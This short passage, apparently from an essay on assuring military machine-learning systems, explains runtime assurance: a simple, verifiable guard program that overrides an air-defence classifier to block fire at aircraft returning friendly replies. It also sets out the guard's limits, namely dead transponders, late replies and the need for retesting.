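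It could also require a hand-written guard around the model. The Pentagon's guidebook for autonomous systems lists runtime assurance as a method, in which a simpler, well-tested program generally watches a complex one and overrides it when necessary. In the battery, the guard could block fire at anything that sends a friendly reply. It would protect the fast fighters however often the developers retrained the classifier, and engineers could check it to the highest level of DO-178C. It would not help the jet with the dead transponder. It would also fail if the reply arrived too late, so engineers would still have to retest it after an edit to ordinary code, such as the speed threshold that slowed the processing of replies.
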